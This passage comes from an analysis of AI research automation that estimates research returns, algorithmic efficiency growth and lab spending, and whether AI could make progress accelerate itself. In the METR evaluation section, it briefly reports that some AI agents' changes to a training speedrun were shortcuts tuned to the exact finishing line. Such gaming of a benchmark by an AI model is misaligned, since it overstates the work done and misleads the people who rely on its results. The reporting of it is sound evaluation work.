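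The same records can also give a low r. From record 19 to the end, cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while training time fell 57%, or 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The definition based on cumulative effort then gives an r of about 0.5. The two estimates agree only when growth is steady, and it was not steady over the two years of this new contest. The lower estimate also counts effort only from May 2024, which omits earlier work on training language models. Including that work would make the proportional growth in effort smaller and r larger, and for a young project the choice of starting point can affect r more than anything in the data.

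### What AI agents achieve for the same money

METR wanted the human price mainly as a yardstick for AI. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, here by editing the training code and running experiments. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. If s(x) is the agent's percentage speed-up after spending x dollars, the horizon is the point where

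s(x) = x / 2,500

The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents find easy gains cheaply but run out of ideas sooner than people do. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon.

METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and chip time. Repeated runs showed that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from selecting lucky timings. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300, with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 50% to 60% of these gains and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes were shortcuts tuned to the exact finishing line.

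These amounts are small compared with the human effort. At $2,500 per 1%, doubling efficiency costs about $173,000, and the best horizon is 2% of that. The money saved is even smaller, because at the horizon the agent has saved nothing compared with hiring people. The saving peaks earlier, when another dollar buys as much improvement from a person as from the agent, and a sensible manager would switch to people then. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, running it again wouldn't double the gain.

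The horizons depend heavily on the human price. At $1,000 per 1%, they fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. At $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400, and the $14,400 figure exceeds the planned budget for a run. METR probably undercounted human hours, so its main figures are more likely to understate the agents' performance than to overstate it. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. Cheaper experiments would help less than that share suggests, because the agents' progress had largely levelled off.

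Earlier AI work had also used up some of the easy gains. By March 2026, an AI agent shared credit with a person for four records. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them, about the size of METR's best results. Starting from an older record would have avoided this problem. METR tried this with record 12, but Claude Opus 4.7 reused later improvements that it had learned about in training, so METR discarded those runs.

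The results are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among the models missing from the test, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The low horizons measured in July are therefore probably a poor guide to what agents could do on the speedrun by the end of the year.

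They also exclude people working with AI, which is how most AI research happens. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such people. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. If that held for all of a laboratory's research, and labour had a weight of 0.5 in total effort, the newer model would multiply total effort by about 1.3. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't measure the full uplift. But the subtraction in the Jones model requires only the *growth* of AI's multiplier, which a comparison between successive models measures directly, at least for one task.

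## Language-model training: better algorithms or larger runs?

The calculations so far have taken the rate of software progress, g, as given. It is easy to measure in the speedrun, where the target and the chips are fixed. But frontier developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods. Each release combines better software with a larger training run, and researchers have to work out afterwards how much each contributed.

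They usually start from a scaling law, an equation that relates training compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Loss falls towards a floor, L₀, as training compute T grows. To allow for better software, multiply T by an efficiency that grows at rate g over t years:

L − L₀ = k · (T · e^(gt))^(−s)

Here k is a constant and s measures how strongly compute reduces the loss. Taking logarithms gives

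ln(L − L₀) = ln k − s · ln T − s·g · t

A regression on models of different sizes and dates estimates how much the loss falls with each log point of run size (s) and with each year of better methods (s·g). Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives g, the rate at which methods improve. If a tenfold larger run lowers the loss as much as two years of better methods, g is ln 10 divided by 2, or about 1.15 log points a year.

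Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a fuller version of this equation, with separate terms for model size and quantity of training text, to data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, or 1.04 log points.

The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64x a year down to 1.5x. It is this wide partly because developers introduced better methods and larger runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in the regression. The US productivity data had the same problem.

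Developers also choose the size of a run after testing their methods on a small scale. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias g in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated effect of scale includes some of the effect of their methods, and g is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, g is too high.

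Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. Experiments with fixed methods give an exponent on training data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. This exponent is the denominator of g, so an exponent nine times too small makes g nine times too large. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Taken literally, the correction would reduce 2.8x a year to about 1.12x a year, or 3.5x in total over eleven years.

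### Later estimates

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced loss with a single capability score fitted from 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Each increase of 1 in the natural log of compute added 0.168 units of capability on average. Frontier models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year (0.297/0.168 = 1.77 in natural log terms).

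The estimate of software progress depends heavily on the choice of model family. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4x a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x, because compute appears to help Llama 3.1 less, which leaves more of the improvement to attribute to software.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Methods that all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5x over roughly 1.6 years, or about 3.5x a year. But in the regression, the entire gain falls between the first and second of three periods, with none between the second and third, so the yearly average is too low for the first part of the window and too high for the second.

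After adjusting for date and compute, Mertens and colleagues also found that among models from a single developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Comparing two releases from one laboratory is therefore a poor way to measure its g.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | g (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.5x–64x) | 1.0 |
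| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, methods shared across developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5x | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6x (1x–50x) | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10x (2x–50x) | 2.3 |

The first three estimates mostly reflect pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The last also covers post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so Epoch AI's figure relies partly on judgement.

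### Two changes whose gains grow with the run

The estimate by Ho and colleagues, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x. They did not observe a gain that large directly, and they warned that some innovations may give little benefit in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible.

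They began with ablation experiments, in which they put an old component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested changes in how a model represents word order, how it keeps its internal values stable and how training adjusts its weights, among others. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2x.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change of architecture described below, gives 21.7x, but the changes together produced only 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these three improvements raises the total to about 76x, which is far below 22,000x but well above the 3.5x that Whitfill's correction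 would leave. A full ninefold correction therefore looks too severe.

Next they tested whether the gains depend on the size of the run. They trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a leading design before the transformer was introduced in 2017) at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The exponent s was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer without several of the post-2017 improvements, and 0.067 for an LSTM. Those improvements save a similar proportion of compute at every size, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size.

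An LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067) to match a transformer trained with compute T. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, which grows as T^0.39, so a tenfold larger run multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29x to reach a harder one. The extrapolated advantage at the size of 2017 training runs is 77x.

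The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide training compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for this. With ten times the compute, it recommends a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

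The two formulas give similar results near the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the older one wastes more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas to calculate the gain, without training any models. They assumed that developers had followed the older formula and then switched to the newer one, which is uncertain for many models.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10^22 operations, they multiply the gains as follows:

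| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the other changes tested | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The 22,000x estimate is 6.5 times the total from Gundlach and colleagues. Their total counts from 2012 and averages about 2.1x a year, while the 22,000x estimate covers only nine years and averages about 3x a year.

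The main weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The experiments used runs about 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023, and the effect of a small error in an exponent grows over that range. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves tied to the experimental result at 10^16 operations. That range includes the older total of 22,000x, so the experiments don't refute it.

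LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large sizes than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured gain throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the importance of scale is a firmer result than the 3,360x figure.

### A rate that depends on the starting point

If a new method's advantage grows with the size of the run, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows 4.1x a year while their methods stay the same. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year (slightly more with the rounded exponents above), but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so progress by that measure is 0% a year.

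Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to compare growing runs with runs of fixed size. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for runs that grew along the historical trend. For runs fixed at 10^18 operations, it doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from replacing the LSTM.

This matters for measuring AI's contribution to research. Suppose analysts use an exponent s_old, estimated from older methods, while the laboratory's current methods have a higher exponent, s_new. If the laboratory changes nothing except the size of its runs, and training compute grows at rate g_T, the analysts will find

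apparent g = (s_new/s_old − 1) · g_T

In the transformer series, g_T was 1.41 log points a year and the apparent g against LSTMs was 0.49, so each log point of growth in training compute produced about 0.35 log points of apparent software progress. If the laboratory increased its runs by 10x a year instead of 4.1x, apparent g would rise from 0.49 to 0.80. With r at 1, the Jones model's subtraction would attribute the extra 0.31 to AI, as a multiplier growing by about 1.36x a year, even though neither AI nor the researchers had done anything differently. When runs stop growing, the error reverses, and the fall in apparent progress can hide a real contribution from AI.

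The 0.35 figure comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs, which frontier laboratories no longer use. Comparing the models of 2025 and 2026 requires knowing whether newer methods also work better in larger runs. Mixture-of-experts models may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant 2x efficiency gain, but Forethought cites one study that found 7x at 10^22 operations and another that found 20x at 10^20. In both studies, the advantage grew with scale. Reinforcement learning may be another example, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has yet measured how the efficiency gains from reinforcement learning change with compute.

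Epoch AI shares Chan and colleagues' concern that larger training runs have inflated existing estimates of r. For example, suppose measured progress in the baseline years was 1.04 log points and effort grew by 1.0. If 0.49 of that progress came from larger runs, r falls from 1.04 to 0.55. An automated research workforce with a fixed supply of training compute would then be much less likely to start an accelerating feedback loop.

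### Better data

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone can explain the faster estimates. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. At 10x progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar. Drawing on Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Epoch AI argues that much of the difference comes from training data. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic text with other models.

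Some of this gain comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models with known distillation for this reason and still finds fast progress. Epoch AI is therefore not convinced that data explains the whole gap.

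Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and methods separately. They took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12x efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7x. Together, they improved efficiency by about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so the gains overlap here too.

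These runs were small, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think the main value of better recipes was that they made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A test at one small size can't measure that benefit. The result is good evidence that data mattered in small pretraining runs, but it doesn't establish how the gains divide at the frontier.

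If data does explain much of the gain, H should include spending on data. Otherwise, the effect of that spending will be mistaken for AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues report that almost no estimates of laboratories' data spending exist. Excluding all data improvements from AI's share would be equally wrong, because AI can also improve data by writing training examples or testing filters.

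### How much of the standard estimate survives

Some evidence for fast progress doesn't depend on larger training runs. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about the same compute as GPT-3 from 2020, and it scores much higher on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. From this and related models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The comparison holds compute roughly fixed, so larger runs can't explain the improvement, though better data might. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

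Ho and colleagues did consider scale. They tried about 90 versions of their equation, including some with exponents that changed over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the main version, but no better. They also compared models that reached the same loss in different years, without fitting a scaling law, and found that the compute required halved every 12 to 17 months, a gain of 1.6x to 2x a year. This is slower than their main estimate but still fast.

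Even if past gains depended on scale, future gains may not. Gundlach and colleagues' finding fits a model in which

capability = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms help in this model only while A is below T, so progress stops if training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case and suggest another explanation, that developers looked for methods that work well in large runs because they expected their runs to grow. With a fixed supply of compute, human or AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical data cannot rule this out, because frontier developers have never had to work for long without more compute.

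A consistent error in g also matters less for measuring AI's contribution than the wide intervals suggest. In a steady period the subtraction uses only the ratio g/r, and a method that doubles every estimate of g also doubles r. The errors no longer cancel if analysts mix methods. Suppose H grows at 1.0 log point a year throughout, and analysts estimate r from Ho and colleagues' g of 1.04 in the baseline years but use Epoch AI's 2.3 for the present. They will find an AI multiplier growing by more than 3x a year, even if the pace of software progress never changed.

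## OpenAI and Anthropic: combining staff and experiment compute into one measure

The other half of r is the growth of research effort. At a frontier laboratory, measuring it means adding together people and chips, which have no common unit and grow at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues combine them through money. In their index, effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, and each input counts in proportion to its share of research spending:

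g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

L is human researchers, E is experiment compute, and K is the inference compute that runs AI research assistants. The S terms are spending shares, which add up to 1. To get the growth of H, the effort from people and their experiments, we leave out K and rescale the other two shares.

### Counting inputs or deflating the bill

The same growth rate can come from a company's accounts. Take the growth of total research spending and subtract the growth of input prices, again weighted by spending shares:

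g_R = g_spend − g_prices

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers' pay and $2 billion on experiment compute. Over the next year its inputs change as follows, in log points:

| Input | Weight | Quantity | Price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Experiment compute | 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Weighted average | | 1.27 | −0.13 | 1.13 |

Counting people and chips gives growth of 1.27. Spending grew by only 1.13, but prices fell by 0.13 on average, and subtracting that fall gives 1.27 again. The two methods agree because spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so the growth rates add up in every row and therefore in the average. (Over a whole year the shares drift a little, and the average of the opening and closing shares is a good approximation.)

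This agreement follows from the accounting alone and would hold even if half the chips sat unused, so it is not evidence that the weights reflect what each input contributes to research.

### Why spending shares can serve as weights

The right weight for an input is its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory has 1% more of that input. Spending shares equal elasticities if the laboratory minimises its costs. Suppose the last million dollars spent on chips added more to research than the last million spent on pay. The laboratory could then do more research on the same budget by moving money from pay to chips, and it would keep moving money until the two were equally productive at the margin. At that point, for every input i,

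p_i = μ · ∂R/∂X_i

where p_i is the input's price, X_i its quantity and μ a constant that is the same for all inputs. Multiplying both sides by X_i turns the left side into spending on the input. If doubling every input doubles R, the terms (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i add up to R, so each input's share of spending equals (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i/R, which is its elasticity. Assuming that R doubles costs nothing, because R has no natural unit and the exponent λ in the Jones model absorbs any diminishing returns to total effort.

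The index doesn't need the Cobb-Douglas form, which has fixed exponents. If compute becomes the scarcer input and its share of spending rises, its weight rises too. The weights also come from the laboratories, unlike the weight of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk gave compute.

Cost minimisation is a strong assumption for companies that double or triple in size every year. A laboratory that wants more chips than its suppliers can deliver would gain more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of pay, so compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. Long contracts cause errors in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares are still informative because they show what the company believed each input was worth. That is a reasonable defence of using the weights as a rough guide, but it doesn't establish whether compute's weight is 0.6 or 0.8.

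### Staff and compute up to 2025

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth rates vary by company and by source. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* compares counts from media reports with counts from market research firms. The media reports imply growth of 1.7x a year at OpenAI and 3x at Anthropic, while the post's preferred rates are 2x at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at Google DeepMind. The two kinds of source have differed by a factor of about two on OpenAI's headcount since the end of 2023, and the market research firms don't publish their methods.

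The best-documented year of compute spending is OpenAI's 2024. Epoch AI based its estimate on investor documents that journalists had seen. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute, and added the $3 billion for training to get about $5 billion for research and development.

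Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion total. Even the high estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of that total, so the finding that most of the money wasn't spent on final training runs is fairly safe.

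Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the number of operations its models needed, the likely efficiency of the chips and their rental price.

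| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on Hailuo, its family of video models. One Hailuo model may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the whole family lowers the share to about 12%.

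The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on experiment compute, because it also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Growth in total research compute is a much better stand-in for growth in experiment compute than growth in final training runs is. Developers used to publish the size of their final runs, but those runs can shrink while experiment compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's research compute spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If the final runs' share of that spending had doubled to 20% in 2025, spending on everything else would still have grown by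 0.47 log points, compared with 0.59 for the total.

### An estimate of r for OpenAI

With these inputs we can calculate r for OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to 2025. Annual compute spending grew by about 1.3 log points a year (3.7x) and staff by about 0.85 (2.3x). The 2024 budget gives the weights. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their shares in the company and using a broader definition of research spending raises it to about 75%. The midpoint is 0.67, so

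g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

If efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year, or 3x, then r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

That is just below 1, the value at which a fully automated research process would start to speed itself up. But a small change to any of the four numbers except the weight is enough to raise r above 1. Each row of the table changes one number and keeps the other three fixed.

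| Number changed | Value used | r reaches 1 at | Alternative value | r with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 1.1 (3.0x) | 1.15 (3.2x) | 2.3 (10x) | 2.0 |
| Growth in compute | 1.3 (3.7x) | 1.22 (3.4x) | 0.59 (1.8x) | 1.6 |
| Growth in staff | 0.85 (2.3x) | 0.69 (2.0x) | 0.53 (1.7x) | 1.05 |
| Weight on compute | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The alternative figure for efficiency is Epoch AI's best guess for all training. The alternative for compute is the projected growth in OpenAI's research compute spending from 2024 to 2025, and the alternative for staff comes from media reports. The alternative weight on compute is based on the same $700 million of salaries and all $5 billion of research compute spending. This weight is probably too high because the salary figure leaves out pay in shares.

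The growth rate of efficiency affects r most, followed by that of compute. Staff growth has less effect because people account for only a third of the index. When several numbers change together, r varies much more. It is about 4 with efficiency growth of 10x and the slower growth rates for compute and staff, and about 0.8 with efficiency growth of 2.8x and the higher weight on compute.

The example also measures compute in dollars. The rental price of computation has been falling, so the quantity of compute grew faster than spending. If the price fell by 25% a year, an illustrative figure, compute grew by 1.59 log points instead of 1.3, and r drops to 0.82.

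A fixed supply of chips would make the threshold much harder to reach. The condition that r exceeds 1 assumes automation multiplies all research effort. If AI multiplies only labour, which has a weight of 0.33, then with r at 0.96 the feedback is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, and r would have to exceed 3. This calculation assumes the Cobb-Douglas case. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than that, the feedback is weaker still.

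Estimates of AI's contribution to research can depend as much on the choice of data as on what AI did. Suppose r is 1 and a company's efficiency grew by 1.1 log points in 2025. If H grew by 1.15, AI's multiplier shrank slightly. If research compute grew by only 0.59, H grew by 0.67 and AI's multiplier grew by 0.43, or about 1.5x.

Anthropic's figures are harder to use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grew 4x a year, but this includes compute for serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI could not separate staffing from Anthropic's other expenses, so there is no Anthropic-specific weight. Applying OpenAI's weight gives growth in Anthropic's effort of about 1.2 to 1.3 log points a year, depending on the staff count. Estimating r for Anthropic would also require its rate of efficiency growth, which nobody outside the company has measured.

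### Employees who don't do research

The staff figures cover all employees. Epoch AI, whose *AI companies* database is the source of many of these estimates, warns that sources don't count staff consistently and that many OpenAI employees work in support roles. Epoch AI also found that sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this hiring had increased sharply over the previous year.

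If a company's sales staff grow faster than its researchers, total headcount overstates the growth of research labour, and r comes out too low. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 people to 2,340, while its research staff grow from 600 to 1,000. Headcount grows by 0.85 log points, but research staff by only 0.51. Using 0.51 in the OpenAI example raises r from 0.96 to 1.06.

### Ideas from outside the laboratory

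Laboratories also use research they didn't pay for. The transformer relies on residual connections, a technique from image recognition that makes deep networks easier to train, and OpenAI and its rivals can read each other's papers. Universities have less money than the leading companies, and their research effort has probably grown more slowly. Suppose outside research makes up half of the effort behind a laboratory's progress and grows by 0.3 log points a year. Total effort then grows by about 0.73 instead of 1.15, and r is 1.5.

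Half is probably too high, since many academic ideas have never been tested in a large training run and some fail there. Borrowing from other frontier laboratories changes r less, because their effort has grown about as fast as OpenAI's. Still, this error and the one from counting sales staff both make r too low, while the falling price of compute makes it too high.

### Compute that runs AI researchers

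Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research. They left K out of their calculation because they thought its share of spending was probably still small. That share may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

This gap is worse than a missing input when separating AI's contribution from investment, because a company's "research compute" may include the chips that run its coding agents. If it does, an analyst who treats the whole amount as experiment compute counts the agents' work as part of H, and so subtracts the contribution they are trying to measure.

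Even a full record of spending on inference wouldn't capture AI's contribution, because a dollar spent on a better model buys more research than one spent on last year's. Unless someone adjusts the price of inference for quality, the index includes the growth in compute but not the improvement in the model.

### A missing price index

Without counts of researchers and chips, outsiders have to start from spending, which requires a price index for AI research. No such index exists, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard index would fit, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't.

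Bloom and colleagues divided research budgets by the average pay of American graduates. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. Dividing this payroll by a graduate wage of $100,000 a year would count each employee as at least 12 researchers. Doubling everyone's pay would double the measure even if the company hired nobody.

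It is hard to tell how much of a pay rise is a change in price. Competition between laboratories can drive up the pay of the same people without changing research effort, but if a company pays more to hire better researchers, some of the increase is extra effort. When staff are paid in company shares, the recorded cost can also rise with the company's valuation.

Using a wage index for the whole budget would distort the result in the other direction. In the earlier example with $3 billion of spending, total spending grew by 1.13 log points. Subtracting wage growth of 0.2 gives effort growth of 0.93, but the true figure is 1.27. With efficiency growth of 1.1, r would be 1.18 instead of 0.87.

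### How much research a better model must add

Cunningham and colleagues used the index to ask whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with one more log point of compute score about 6.5 points higher, and they assumed that a log point of efficiency adds the same amount. The product then exceeds 1 if each ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

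With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain in a model's score raises research effort by 15%. The extra effort eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5), enough for another round of the same size. If effort rises by less than 15%, each round is smaller than the one before.

To see how close AI had come to the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, the evidence didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.09, so each point added roughly 9% to productivity, which is below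 the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and because the gain applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort. Applying the labour weight of 0.33 from the OpenAI example reduces the 9% to about 3%.

The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks because it depends on r. If efficiency grows by 10x a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it but 3% would not. The 6.5 is also questionable, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better algorithms and larger runs aren't interchangeable.

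Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of better models without a survey. They treat AI's research labour as K·C^γ, where K is inference compute, C is capability and γ measures how much capability matters relative to compute. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth 0.15 to 0.3 log points of extra inference compute. If labs minimise costs, each point raises total research effort by γ times inference's share of research spending. If that share is 10%, each point adds 1.5% to 3%. Reaching 15% would require inference to take at least half of all research spending.

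This second estimate fits the 3% figure, but it assumes that laboratories have already adjusted their spending to what AI is worth. A company that has just raised one input's share 100-fold in six months probably hasn't finished adjusting.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had multiplied staff productivity by 1.4 and the next eight had accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have added about 13%, before adjusting for labour's weight. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is from September 2026, before METR's November report.

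The condition concerns only what would happen if laboratories stopped hiring people and buying chips, so failing to meet it doesn't mean AI adds little to research.

### Figures that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues name three unknowns that matter most: how fast efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between the inputs, and how much models contribute directly, for example as a share of technical advances. Each fault in the index has a corresponding request:

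- Staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and show seniority, so that sales hiring no longer counts as research effort.
- Spending on experiments and on research inference, reported separately and over time.
- Total research spending, together with a price index that the company builds from its own pay and compute costs.
- The training compute of models released since 2024, and efficiency measured at several sizes of run.

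Some of this is starting to appear. Denain and Wu expected share sales to be the next good source. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. It contains quarterly compute costs from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charts them against revenue.

Accounts can't show whether spending shares are the right weights. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

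The managers' answers would give both the weights and λ, which smooth historical data can't supply on its own. Suppose they expect progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times with twice the compute and 1.68 times with both. In the Jones model, doubling all effort speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, so λ is log₂ 1.68, or about 0.75. Labour's weight is log₂ 1.2 divided by 0.75, or 0.35, and compute's is 0.65. Managers might be wrong, but unlike outside analysts, they have watched projects run short of people and of chips.

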